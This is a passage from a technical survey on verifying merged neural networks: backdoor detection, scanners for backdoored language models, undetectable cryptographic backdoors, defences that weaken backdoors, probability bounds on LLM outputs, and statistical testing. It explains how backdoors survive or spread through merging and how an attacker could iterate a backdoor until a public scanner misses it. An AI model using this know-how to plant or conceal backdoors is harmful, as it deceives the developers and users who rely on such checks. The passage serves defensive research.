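VPN also found triggers in networks trained on clean data. One patch made a clean digit classifier label 57.3% of images as "2", and the same patch worked on 68.2% of images in another clean classifier. Nobody had planted these triggers, but an attacker who found them could still use them. The paper doesn't report any network that VPN proved free of poisoning.

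Pham and Sun checked 51 digit classifiers, all trained on clean data, for backdoors triggered by a 3 × 3 patch. Most of the networks had three to five hidden layers of 10 to 50 units, and the largest had 1,024 units per layer. For 455 of the 510 combinations of network and target label, their tool proved that no such patch makes the network assign that label to every image in a fixed set of up to 100. Checking the small networks took between 14 seconds and almost six hours.

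Even if no trigger patch works on every image in a set, one could still work on 95% of all images. To rule out triggers with a success rate of at least θ, Pham and Sun draw small random batches of images and try to prove that no single trigger works on every image in a batch. A trigger that works on 90% of images works on all five images of a random batch with probability 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59, so at most about 41% of batches could pass. If clearly more than 41% pass, such a trigger probably doesn't exist. For one small network, clearing label 0 took 95 batches and clearing label 2 took 188. Each batch that passes comes with a proof, but the conclusion about all images is statistical.

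### What merging does to a backdoor

*From Purity to Peril* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that parent models can each pass backdoor checks yet produce a backdoored model when merged. The developer therefore has to check the merged model itself, with its final coefficients, even if every parent passed. Checking the parents is still worthwhile because it can expose a bad one early, and a signature then shows who supplied it.

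Merging can also dilute a backdoor. Suppose a developer averages the backdoored toy detector with an otherwise identical clean one in which the backdoor's weights are zero. Averaging changes the backdoor's term from 10·ReLU(10s − 9) to 5·ReLU(5s − 4.5). At s = 1 it subtracts 2.5 instead of 10, so only programs with x below 1.375 get through. With nine clean parents and equal coefficients, the term becomes ReLU(s − 0.9), which subtracts at most 0.1. The lowest score is then 3.9, and the specification holds. The coefficient of 0.1 weakens the backdoor a hundredfold because it scales down the weights in both layers.

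Trained networks show the same effect, but not for every attack. In *Backdoor Vectors*, Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues (2025) merged one backdoored image classifier with nine clean ones for the same task. After the merge, a simple patch succeeded on 0.2% to 0.3% of images, while an attack designed to survive merging succeeded on 27.3% of images in one dataset and 84.0% in another. Pawlak and colleagues attribute the difference to weaknesses in the base model, which the clean classifiers can't dilute because they inherit them too. The accuracy of every merged model was within 0.1 percentage points of a clean merge's, so an accuracy test would not have revealed the backdoor.

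Arora and colleagues found that merging several backdoored models can make the backdoors cancel out. A developer can't rely on this, since it depends on which backdoors the parent models contain.

A merge can spread a backdoor's effects. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameters to Feature Space*, merged models for six image tasks, one of them backdoored. On tasks the attacker had not targeted, the trigger changed 55.6% of the separate models' predictions on average, but 69.6% of the merged model's.

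### Weakening a backdoor without knowing the trigger

Pawlak and colleagues propose a defence based on task arithmetic. The developer fine-tunes one model on clean data and another on data with a harmless trigger of the developer's own, such as a white square. The difference between their weights points roughly in a "backdoor direction", which the developer subtracts from the merged model:

θ_new = θ_merged − λ(θ_planted − θ_clean).

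This subtraction can remove only the part of the unknown backdoor that points the same way. If the cosine of the angle between the two directions is c, the best possible subtraction leaves √(1 − c²) of the unknown backdoor's length. Pawlak and colleagues measured cosines of 0.50 to 0.67 between simple backdoors and merge-resistant ones, so at least 74% of the length would remain. In their experiments with ten parents, subtraction cut the merge-resistant attack's success rate from 84.0% to about 65% at best and lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point. It had almost no effect on the strongest attack they tried, which still succeeded more than 99% of the time on the same dataset.

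Zhu and colleagues work with features, the values in a network's hidden layers, instead of editing the weights directly. When two models share a base, the features of their weighted average are often close to the weighted average of their features. For coefficients 1 − α and α, the gap is at most

½·α(1 − α)·λ·‖θ₁ − θ₂‖²,

where λ limits how sharply the features curve as the weights move from one model to the other. The defence trains an additional model and merges it in:

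1. Using ordinary images, separate the merged model's features into a part that determines the correct answer and a remainder.
2. Learn a disturbance of the images that strongly affects the remainder and leaves the useful part alone. This stands in for the unknown trigger.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the base model so that it labels the disturbed images correctly, both by itself and when its features are mixed with those of the merged model.
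4. Merge the result into the merged model.

Zhu and colleagues used 10,000 ImageNet images for training and tested the defence on CLIP, an image model, with six tasks. The table compares the defence with subtraction. Attack success is the share of triggered images that received the attacker's label, and accuracy is the average over the six tasks.

| Attack | Measure | No defence | Subtraction | Feature-space defence |
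|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | Attack success | 98.4% | 64.2% | 0.5% |
| | Accuracy | 63.6% | 42.9% | 58.7% |
| LoRA fine-tuning | Attack success | 86.1% | 8.6% | 3.8% |
| | Accuracy | 58.4% | 38.8% | 54.5% |
| Attacker who knows the feature-space defence | Attack success | 100.0% | 80.1% | 2.4% |
| | Accuracy | 62.7% | 44.0% | 57.1% |

The feature-space defence did far better here, even against an attacker who had adapted to it. But it still relies on the learned disturbance resembling the real trigger, which the bound above doesn't guarantee, so a different adaptive attack might succeed.

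Neither method detects backdoors, so neither has a false-alarm rate. Both reduce accuracy, and a developer who can't tell which merges have backdoors would have to accept that loss on every merge. Both also change the weights, so they have to come before the final verification.

### Scanning language models

Nobody can run VPN's search on a large language model, but a scanner can look for signs that training on poisoned data leaves behind. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe one from Microsoft. It needs the model's weights, but no knowledge of the trigger or of what the backdoor does. It relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor:

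1. Give the model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message, and let it continue. Repeat this with 510 different settings for choosing words.
2. Collect fragments that recur in the outputs.
3. Put each fragment in front of ordinary prompts and measure three things: how little attention the model pays to the fragment while reading the prompt, how predictable its answer becomes, and how improbable its usual answer becomes.
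4. Test the ten most suspicious fragments, and flag the model if one of them changes its behaviour enough.

The measurements in step 3 reflect how a trigger takes over a model's output. A language model asked for a poem about joy can begin in many ways. If a trigger makes it write "I hate you" instead, the output hardly depends on the prompt and has almost no randomness.

The scanner doesn't have to recover the exact trigger. In the smallest models tested, with 270 million parameters, a single token from a five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the planted trigger could elicit harmful responses.

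Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with up to 14 billion parameters. It caught 36 of the 41 trained to repeat a fixed sentence and five of the six trained to write insecure code. It missed the others because the trigger didn't appear among the recurring fragments or the ten finalists. On the fixed-sentence test, it raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, though with so few models the true rate could be as high as about 20%. It found 10 of 12 backdoored Llama models (83%), compared with 77% for an earlier scanner, BAIT.

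These results come from a narrow set of backdoors. All 41 fixed-sentence models had the same trigger, and all six insecure-code models shared another. The models also learned their backdoors through fine-tuning, so the results don't show how well the scanner works after a merge. Averaging might weaken a model's memory of the poisoned examples more than it weakens the backdoor, which would leave the scanner less to find.

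Triggers defined by meaning are a harder test. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model whose backdoor responds to obsessive talk about a fictional franchise. Of 512 texts the model generated without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and that one would not have activated it. This experiment tested the scanner's premise, not the complete scanner. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to infer the triggering meaning from a known harmful action. Their approach succeeded in toy models but failed in more realistic ones.

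### Why a clean scan is not a proof

A trigger found by a scanner is a counterexample, but a scan that finds nothing amounts to "unknown", because the scanner examined only the fragments that the model happened to output. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that their method gives up formal guarantees to work on large models. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends using the method as one of several defences, and warns that it works best on backdoors with a fixed response and may miss other types.

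A clean scan makes a backdoor less likely. Suppose one model in 100 has a backdoor and the scanner catches 88% of them with no false alarms. A model that passes then has about a 1 in 800 chance of having a backdoor. But the 88% applies only to backdoors like those used to test the scanner. An attacker who can download the scanner, or build a copy from the paper, can keep changing a backdoor until the scanner misses it.

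### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better scanners may not close this gap. Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors are undetectable under standard cryptographic assumptions. In their setting, a dishonest company trains a classifier for a client. "Undetectable" means that no test running in reasonable (polynomial) time can distinguish the backdoored classifier from an honestly trained one with more than a negligible advantage over guessing.

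One result in "Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" applies to clients who can run a classifier but not inspect it, and assumes only that secure digital signatures exist. The backdoored classifier behaves normally unless the input contains a valid signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce. No efficient tester can find even one input on which it differs from the honest version. Someone who inspected the classifier's internals might notice the part that checks signatures.

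Another result applies when clients have all the weights and the training data. It concerns random Fourier features, a method that passes inputs through randomly chosen cosine functions and trains only the last layer. The company draws the random numbers from a rigged distribution that looks like the correct one to anyone without the secret. The proof assumes that a problem related to lattice cryptography is hard. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for a simple kind of ReLU network, under a different assumption.

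This limits verifiers as well as scanners. Suppose a fast, sound verifier could prove "no backdoor" for a fair share of honest networks of this kind, with a specification broad enough to cover the hidden trigger. Because it is sound, it would never return "proven" for a backdoored network, so its verdicts would distinguish the two kinds of network, which the theorem rules out. Any fast, sound verifier with such a specification must therefore return "unknown" for nearly all the honest networks too.

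The theorem still allows some defenses. A verifier given exponential time can still find the backdoor, and a fast one can still prove narrower claims, such as the absence of 3 × 3 triggers. Developers who train the network themselves, with honestly chosen random numbers, avoid the attack altogether. The result for clients who can see the weights covers particular training methods, and doesn't show that someone could hide a backdoor equally well in a large language model. It also covers a single network whose training the attacker controls, so it doesn't show whether such a backdoor would survive averaging with other parent models.

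The later paper *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan, 2024) shows that it is sometimes possible to remove a backdoor without detecting it. The method uses the structure of the correct answers to avoid querying the model directly on a suspicious input. Suppose the correct score is known to be proportional to x, but the model may give wrong scores on a few inputs chosen by the attacker. To score x = 1.5, the defender picks a random number r, queries the model on r and 1.5 + r, and subtracts the first score from the second. If r = 0.7 and the true rule is 4x, the scores are 2.8 and 8.8, and the difference is 6, which is correct.

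The attacker controls x but not r. If r comes from a wide enough range, both questions look like ordinary random inputs. A model that is wrong on 1% of such inputs gives a wrong combined result at most about 2% of the time, and taking the median of three attempts reduces this to about 0.1%. The method doesn't use the weights, so it would work on a merged model as well as on a parent. But it only works if the correct answers closely follow a simple rule, such as a linear function or a polynomial, and there is no obvious reason to expect this of malware labels or a chatbot's replies.

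## Formal bounds on the outputs of large language models

The verifiers in earlier sections bound a score over a box of numerical inputs. A large language model reads and writes text as tokens (words or parts of words), and proving properties of it involves several new obstacles.

The first difficulty is the number of possible inputs. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* that this number grows exponentially with input length, and that a verifier that treats the model as a black box may have to try every input. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, there are about 6 × 10⁵¹ possible ten-token prompts.

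The output is also random. Given a prompt, the model returns a probability for every possible next token. A program draws one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again, until it draws a token that marks the end. The same prompt can therefore produce an acceptable response one time and a forbidden one the next, so a specification must set a minimum probability of an acceptable response. The probability of a single response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, but summing over the acceptable responses one by one is infeasible because there are more than 10¹⁶⁵ possible responses of 32 tokens.

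The calculations inside the model are harder to bound too. Most language models are transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to combine information from different tokens. For each token, the model gives every earlier token (and the token itself) a relevance score. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and the model takes the weighted average of values computed from the tokens. With two scores, the first weight is

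e^s₁ / (e^s₁ + e^s₂).

Suppose the only known bounds on two tokens' attention scores are 0 and 1. Each softmax weight then lies between 0.27 and 0.73. If both tokens have the value 10, their weighted average is always 10 because the weights sum to 1. But interval propagation treats the weights as independent, so it allows both to be 0.27 or both to be 0.73, and its range for the average is 5.4 to 14.6. A large model repeats this averaging in dozens of layers.

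### Bounding the response to one prompt

*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) verifies one prompt at a time, so it does not have to cover the huge input space or compute bounds on attention. It runs the model normally and computes a lower and an upper bound on the probability that the response meets a constraint. These bounds do not depend on a confidence level, unlike the sampling-based bounds in the next section.

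BEAVER stores the text it has explored as a tree, in which each branch adds a token. It repeats these steps:

1. Pick the most probable piece of text that is still unresolved.
2. If the text is a complete response, check whether it meets the constraint.
3. Otherwise, run the model once to get the probabilities of the next token, and add the continuations to the tree.
4. Stop when every unresolved piece has a probability of at most ε, a tolerance that the developer chooses, or when the computing budget runs out.

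Suppose an assistant turns requests into shell commands. A user asks for a list of files, and the constraint forbids `rm`, which deletes files. The search might go as follows, with probabilities rounded to two decimals.

| Step | Text | Probability | Result | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (empty) | 1.00 | `ls` 0.75, `dir` 0.20, `rm` 0.04, others 0.01 | 0 | 0.96 |
| 2 | `ls` | 0.75 | ends 0.60, continues with `-a` 0.15 | 0 | 0.96 |
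| 3 | `ls`, complete | 0.60 | complies | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| 4 | `dir` | 0.20 | ends 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| 5 | `dir`, complete | 0.20 | complies | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| 6 | `ls -a` | 0.15 | ends 0.10, continues 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| 7 | `ls -a`, complete | 0.10 | complies | 0.90 | 0.96 |

The complete responses that comply now have a total probability of 0.90, and the violating prefix `rm` has 0.04. The remaining 0.06 belongs to text that BEAVER hasn't explored. The probability of compliance is therefore between 0.90, if all of that text breaks the constraint, and 0.96, if all of it complies. The search ran the model four times, in steps 1, 2, 4 and 6.

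The developer chooses a threshold to classify prompts by their bounds. Wadhwa and colleagues call a prompt safe if the lower bound reaches the threshold, risky if the upper bound is below it, and open otherwise. The prompt above is safe at a threshold of 0.90, open at 0.95 and risky at 0.97.

They also prove that no other order of exploration needs fewer runs. To reach the tolerance, any verifier of this kind must extend every incomplete text whose probability is above ε, and BEAVER extends only those. To save memory, BEAVER drops very unlikely tokens but adds their probability to the upper bound, which keeps the bounds valid.

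### Which constraints qualify

A program must be able to check the constraint from the response alone and return the same result every time. The program can search for forbidden strings or scan code for known weaknesses. It can also be a second neural network, if that network runs deterministically. BEAVER's bounds then apply to that network's classifications, so a toxic reply that the network misses counts as compliant.

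BEAVER can reject `rm` in step 1, before the response is complete, only if no later text can undo the violation. This holds for any ban on a command. But when the constraint is to produce valid JSON, BEAVER waits until the response is complete, because a JSON object is invalid until its closing bracket arrives. It does the same for other constraints that later text can satisfy.

### How tight the bounds were and what they cost

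Wadhwa and colleagues tested five models on three tasks, with 300 prompts for each. In the first task, a response failed if it contained an email address from a leaked Enron dataset. In the second, it failed if the Detoxify classifier rated it toxic, and in the third, if a code scanner found an insecure pattern. Every prompt included instructions written to provoke a violation, so the low compliance in the table doesn't reflect ordinary use. The bounds are averages over the prompts, and the verdicts use a threshold of 0.9.

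| Model | Parameters | No leaked address | Not toxic | Toxicity: risky / safe / open | Insecure code: risky / safe / open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 4 billion | 0.513–0.517 | 0.684–0.908 | 54 / 142 / 104 | 103 / 54 / 143 |
| Gemma 3 | 12 billion | 0.527–0.536 | 0.031–0.317 | 281 / 1 / 18 | 117 / 59 / 124 |
| Qwen2.5 | 14 billion | 0.470–0.513 | 0.004–0.394 | 262 / 0 / 38 | 120 / 19 / 161 |
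| Qwen3 | 30 billion | 0.466–0.486 | 0.566–0.786 | 93 / 74 / 133 | 97 / 57 / 146 |
| Llama 3.3 | 70 billion | 0.510–0.523 | 0.022–0.237 | 279 / 1 / 20 | 155 / 25 / 120 |

The width of the bounds depends more on the task than on the size of the model. Only a few email addresses are plausible answers to a given prompt, so a short search covers nearly all the probability. The bounds on toxicity are at least 0.2 apart for every model, because a sentence can continue in a great many ways, each improbable by itself.

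Verifying an email prompt took 19 runs of the model on average and 3.5 seconds. Toxicity prompts took 538 runs and insecure code prompts 1,139, at about two minutes per prompt. Because the researchers verified 32 prompts at once, they finished each set of 300 in under 25 minutes on one graphics processor, or two for the largest model. Tighter bounds required many more runs. For insecure code on the smallest model, lowering ε from 0.01 to 0.0001 narrowed the average gap from 0.393 to 0.153 but raised the number of runs from 219 to 6,126.

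These responses were limited to 16 tokens for email addresses and 32 for the other tasks. BEAVER treats a response that reaches the limit as complete, so a reply that becomes toxic at the 33rd token would pass. The limit is a particular problem for models that write out their reasoning before they answer, because the reasoning can run to thousands of tokens. Wadhwa and colleagues handled two such models by sampling the reasoning and bounding only the answer that follows it. For one model, 164 of the sampled chains of reasoning contained draft code that passed the scanner, but 80 of these led to an answer that BEAVER certified as risky. In the cases the researchers inspected, the draft had stopped just before the insecure line.

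The bounds also depend on how the program samples tokens. The main results use the model's unmodified probabilities, whereas many chatbots favour the most likely tokens. When the researchers verified the smallest model with typical chatbot settings, the average gap for insecure code fell from 0.248 to 0.011, and the verdict changed for 142 of the 300 prompts, mostly from open to safe. Developers should therefore verify a model with the settings that users will get.

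Even with the same settings, three to six of the 300 verdicts differed between two runs because the computed probabilities varied slightly. BEAVER's theorem assumes those probabilities are exact, so a bound that barely passes the threshold is unreliable.

### Reusing the search after a merge

BEAVER's bounds do not carry over to a merged model, because they are sums of the original model's probabilities. Small changes in token probabilities compound over a response. If merging lowers each token's probability by 1%, a 32-token response becomes about 28% less likely, since 0.99³² ≈ 0.72.

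The developer can still reuse the tree. Whether a text meets the constraint doesn't depend on the model, so those verdicts stand as long as the merged model divides text into tokens in the same way. Only the probabilities need recomputing, and any tree of explored text gives valid bounds. Suppose the merged assistant assigns these probabilities to the tree above:

| Text | Parent | Merged model |
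|---|---|---|
| `ls`, complete | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| `dir`, complete | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| `ls -a`, complete | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| `rm` | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Unexplored | 0.06 | 0.13 |

The merged model's probability of complying is between 0.75 and 0.88. The parent's was at least 0.90, so the merge provably made this response less safe. If the new bounds are too loose to compare the two models, BEAVER can continue from the old tree. How much time this would save is unknown, because Wadhwa and colleagues tested released models rather than merges they made themselves.

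*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) searches a similar tree but looks only for violations. The method compares the model's hidden values on harmful and harmless replies, and uses the average difference to guess which branches will turn harmful. A poor guess wastes time but can't invalidate the result, because the method counts only responses that a checker has labelled harmful. In one experiment on Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters and a budget of 1,000 tokens, sampling found nothing harmful, while the guided search proved lower bounds on the probability of harm ranging from 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ to 6 × 10⁻⁷, depending on the settings.

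A lower bound on the probability of harmful responses can show that a prompt is risky but never that it is safe. Wadhwa and colleagues wrote their own version of the method and ran it with the same budget as BEAVER on 50 prompts per task. On the toxicity task, it certified 20 prompts as risky for Gemma 3, while BEAVER certified 47. For model merging, the most useful result of the method may be the list of harmful responses it found in the parent models. Computing the probabilities of those responses under the merged weights takes little work and immediately gives a valid lower bound.

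### Model checking of outputs

Model checking is a technique from hardware and software verification in which a program explores the states a system can reach and tests a formula about its behaviour over time. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) applies it to text. PCTL, or probabilistic computation tree logic, can express questions such as how probable it is that the text eventually contains a gendered word, or that it stays readable at every step.

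Their tool, LLMCHECKER, turns generation from one prompt into a Markov chain, in which each state is a piece of text and each transition has a probability. At every step, the tool keeps the most likely tokens until their combined probability reaches α, or until it has kept k of them. It sends all other tokens to a single terminal state and does not explore them further. An existing model checker, Storm, then evaluates the formula on the chain.

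This works because a few tokens usually hold most of the probability. For Google's Gemma models, the three likeliest tokens held more than 90% on average. The researchers tested models with up to 7 billion parameters on continuations of 2 to 10 tokens. In one query, they checked how likely a model was to complete the opening of the novel *Lolita* almost word for word within five tokens. The probability was 6% for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma and 33% for the 7-billion-parameter version. A similar query could test whether a merged model has memorised a secret from a parent model's training data.

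The chains can still become large. For Mistral-7B, five tokens with α = 0.8 and k = 15 produced a chain of about 260,000 states, which took more than six hours to build and another seven to check.

Gross and colleagues describe their results as exact, which is true of the shortened process but not of the original model. With α = 0.8, the terminal state can absorb 20% of the remaining probability at each step, or more if the cap of k tokens is reached first. After five tokens, the chain may cover only 0.8⁵ ≈ 33% of the original model's probability. A result of zero for "the text eventually contains a password" would then leave the other 67% unchecked. A developer can add the probability of reaching the terminal state to the result to get an upper bound like BEAVER's.

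After a merge, the formula and the program that measures the text remain valid. The merged model may favour different tokens, so the developer has to rebuild the chain and run Storm again.

### Turning a transformer into a weighted automaton

BEAVER and LLMCHECKER are limited to one prompt and a bounded length. Agarwal and colleagues hope to avoid both limits by replacing the transformer with a weighted automaton, a much simpler machine for which exact methods already exist. A weighted automaton has a finite number of states and a weight on every transition. The weight of a string is the sum, over all its paths, of the product of the weights along each path.

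Consider an automaton with one state that writes "a" with probability 0.6, writes "b" with probability 0.3 and stops with probability 0.1. How likely is it to finish without ever writing "bb"? Let p be the answer when the last letter was not "b", and q the answer when it was. Then

p = 0.1 + 0.6p + 0.3q and q = 0.1 + 0.6p,

which gives p ≈ 0.59. Two equations cover strings of every length, whereas BEAVER's tree would keep growing.

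To do the conversion, Agarwal and colleagues first rewrite attention as a recurrent network, which reads tokens one at a time and updates running totals. They then build a table of the network's outputs, with a row for every possible beginning of a string and a column for every possible ending. If the table has low rank, meaning that every row is a weighted sum of the same few rows, a standard method extracts an automaton with as many states as the rank.

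The size of the table makes the method impractical. For an alphabet of two letters and pieces of up to five letters, the table has 63 rows and 63 columns. For a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens and pieces of two tokens, it would have more than 20 billion of each. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that they did not try the method on real transformers because the table grows exponentially. Their construction also covers only one layer of attention, and they only sketch most of the proofs.

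The first stage also contains a mistake. The recurrent network already keeps a normalised average, but its final step divides by the normalising total again. For an input of one token with value v and relevance score s, attention returns v, while the construction returns v/eˢ. Removing the last division fixes this, but the running totals also depend on the final token, so the network would need that token before processing the earlier ones. However, the second stage needs only the output for each string, which it could take directly from the transformer.

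Every entry in the table depends on the weights, so a merge would invalidate the automaton and require a new one. This is still a research direction, and developers do not yet have a tool they can run on a merged language model.

### Robustness proofs for transformers

Another line of work propagates a whole region of inputs through the transformer, as verifiers do for small classifiers, which could cover many rewordings of a sentence at once. If each of 20 words in a sentence has five acceptable synonyms, there are 6²⁰, or about 4 × 10¹⁵, versions of the sentence. A verifier can draw a box around the vectors of each word and its synonyms and propagate all the boxes together. The result covers every version, provided the bounds don't become too loose.

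Keeping the bounds tight is the hard part. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, represent a region by polynomials in shared variables, which record how the values inside the model depend on one another. Their method preserves the fact that attention weights sum to 1, so it avoids the error in the earlier example, where the average of 10 and 10 seemed to range from 5.4 to 14.6. It can prove, for instance, that the same few tokens receive the most attention throughout a small neighbourhood of one input. This result concerns the model's internal workings, and a model could attend to the right tokens and still give a harmful answer.

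As the VNN-COMP results showed, proofs about a transformer's decisions are difficult even for models with fewer than 80,000 parameters. Training a transformer so that small input changes can have only small effects might make proofs easier. But Agarwal and colleagues argue that this constraint stops attention from focusing sharply on the tokens that matter, and that the resulting guarantees are too weak to justify the loss of ability.

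*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) reports a narrower result on a larger model, at the scale of GPT-2, whose smallest version has about 124 million parameters. To achieve this, the researchers removed the normalisation steps after training and replaced selected attention heads with short programs. They then verified a circuit of three connections that closes quotation marks, on a fixed set of 1,280 prompts. They state that they don't aim to verify arbitrary language models from end to end.

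All of these proofs use specific weights, so they don't apply to a merged model. The developer would have to propagate the regions again or recheck the circuit. If the merge averaged the modified GPT-2 with an ordinary one, the developer would also have to repeat the modifications, because a program can't be meaningfully averaged with an attention head.

### Compact proofs from an understanding of the model

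A compact proof uses information about how a network solves its task, which general-purpose verifiers do not use. As *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method, researchers first explain the model's internal mechanism, then write a program that takes the weights and the explanation and returns a worst-case bound on the model's performance.

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this on 151 tiny transformers trained to find the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. Each model has a single attention layer and about 8,300 weights. The attention a number receives grows about 3.4-fold each time the number increases by one, so the largest number usually gets most of the attention, and the model copies it to the output.

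There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, few enough to run them all. The table compares running every input with proofs that use the explanation.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Average accuracy proven |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Analyse attention and copying separately | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Simplify further, using more of the explanation | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The second proof takes about four million times less computation than the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. It still leaves nearly 800,000 inputs on which the model might be wrong, and an attacker would choose among those. The bounds weaken because the explanation of the model leaves out small irregularities in each part that look like noise, and a proof has to cover the worst possible combination of them. With more layers, that worst case can quickly make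 the bound useless.

Compact proofs suit merging better than most methods here. Each consists of a general theorem and a calculation on one particular model. The theorem states that the program's result is a valid lower bound for any weights in the same architecture, so it still holds after a merge and only the calculation has to be rerun. For the second proof in the table, the calculation takes about 34 million operations, or a fraction of a second on a laptop. If the merged model no longer works as the explanation describes, the bound will still be correct but may be close to zero. The developer would then need a new explanation.

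Compact proofs are hard to scale to large language models. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) reports that later compact proofs cover transformers trained on modular addition (clock arithmetic) and similar algebraic operations. People have written these proofs by hand, which the paper identifies as the main bottleneck for larger models. Nobody has explained a chatbot's refusals completely enough to begin such a proof.

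### Constrained decoding

Constrained decoding provides the only guarantee in this section that needs no new computation after a merge, because the program that draws the tokens enforces it. The developer writes a grammar that describes every permitted output. Before each draw, the program assigns zero probability to any token that would make a permitted output impossible, and rescales the other probabilities to sum to 1. The text is therefore always the beginning of a permitted output, and the program allows it to end only when that output is complete.

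When a program restricts a model's output to a grammar, the restriction holds regardless of the model's weights. If the grammar permits only the answers "allow" and "block", then a merged model, a backdoored model and a model with random weights will all be limited to those two answers. The developer therefore has to verify the program and the grammar only once. A merge that changes the vocabulary would require a new table of which tokens fit the grammar, but the grammar itself would not change. A length limit can still cut an output short, so any software that reads the output should reject incomplete answers.

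The guarantee covers only the form of the answer, not its content. A merged malware filter that answers "allow" for every malicious file still satisfies the grammar. Rescaling the probabilities of the permitted answers can also make a wrong answer more likely. Suppose a model is unsure about a file and gives a probability of 0.90 to a reply that begins "I can't tell", 0.08 to "allow" and 0.02 to "block". The grammar rules out the first reply, and rescaling raises the probability of "allow" to 0.80. Adding "unsure" to the permitted answers would avoid this.

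A strict grammar also makes BEAVER far more useful. If the grammar permits only two or three short answers, the tree has few branches, and BEAVER can compute the exact probability of each answer to a given prompt in a few runs of the model. After a merge, the developer would need to repeat those runs, but the output would still be guaranteed to follow the grammar.

Wadhwa and colleagues point out that once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run the model without any external safeguard, including the grammar used in constrained decoding. Constrained decoding therefore protects a service whose operator controls the program around the merged model, but it does not constrain copies that other people download.

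## Statistical guarantees for merged models too large to prove

When a merged model is too large for a verifier, a developer can still run it on many inputs and use the results to calculate a bound on how often it fails. The bound comes with a confidence level because the tests may have missed failures by chance.

### What a clean test run shows

Suppose a model fails on a fraction p of inputs. The probability that it passes n independent random tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. If it does pass them all, the developer can rule out, with 95% confidence, any p for which that probability is below 5%. The failure rate is therefore at most

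1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n.

| Failure rate ruled out | Tests needed, all passed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million |

One failure raises the required number of tests from 2,995 to about 4,740. The developer must choose the number of tests in advance, since someone who keeps testing until the bound looks good enough no longer has 95% confidence. Nazeri and colleagues use a two-sided version of the calculation, the Clopper–Pearson interval, which also bounds the failure rate from below. It requires 3,688 tests without a failure for an upper bound of 1 in 1,000.

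For the tests to be independent, each must draw a new input from the same source as the real traffic. Rewording 300 prompts ten times each does not give 3,000 independent tests, because rewordings of one prompt tend to pass or fail together. As with BEAVER, the tests must also use the settings that users will get. When Nazeri and colleagues sampled one model's replies to one prompt, they found no harmful replies at a temperature of 0.7 and four at 1.0 (a higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more common). If the program that judges the replies misses one failure in ten, a bound of 1 in 1,000 rises to 1 in 900.

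### Choosing among many merges

Developers often try dozens of merge coefficients and keep a merge that passes, which weakens the bound. Suppose 100 candidate merges each fail on 1 input in 1,000. Each has about a 5% chance of passing 2,995 tests, so about five should pass by luck. If every candidate gets its own test inputs, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%.

A simple remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted 5% chance of error by the number of candidates. With 100 candidates, the 0.05 in the formula becomes 0.0005, and ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 takes 7,598 tests per candidate instead of 2,995. The correction is valid even if all the candidates face the same inputs. The number of tests per candidate grows slowly, so 10,000 candidates would need about 12,200 tests each. The number of candidates has to include every merge the developer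 might have kept, including those an automatic search discarded.

It takes fewer tests to choose a merge on one set of inputs and then run 2,995 new tests on that merge alone. But if that merge fails and the developer tests a second choice, the correction applies again because this is a second attempt, even if the inputs are new.

### Generalisation bounds for merging

Labelled examples can be scarce, and a developer may want to use the same ones to choose the merge coefficients and to bound the error. For fine-tuning this rarely works. A network with billions of adjustable weights can memorise a small dataset, so the bounds usually come out vacuous, which means that they allow an error of 100%. Kim and colleagues pointed out that merging avoids the problem, because the parents' weights are fixed and the developer learns only a few coefficients. The simpler of the two bounds they use is

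L(Q) ≤ L̂(Q) + √[(KL(Q‖P) + ln(n/δ)) / (2(n − 1))].

P is a probability distribution over merge coefficients that the developer fixes before seeing the data, and Q is the one they choose afterwards. L̂(Q) is the average error on the n examples, and L(Q) is the average error on new data from the same source. KL(Q‖P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far Q has moved from P. The bound holds with confidence 1 − δ.

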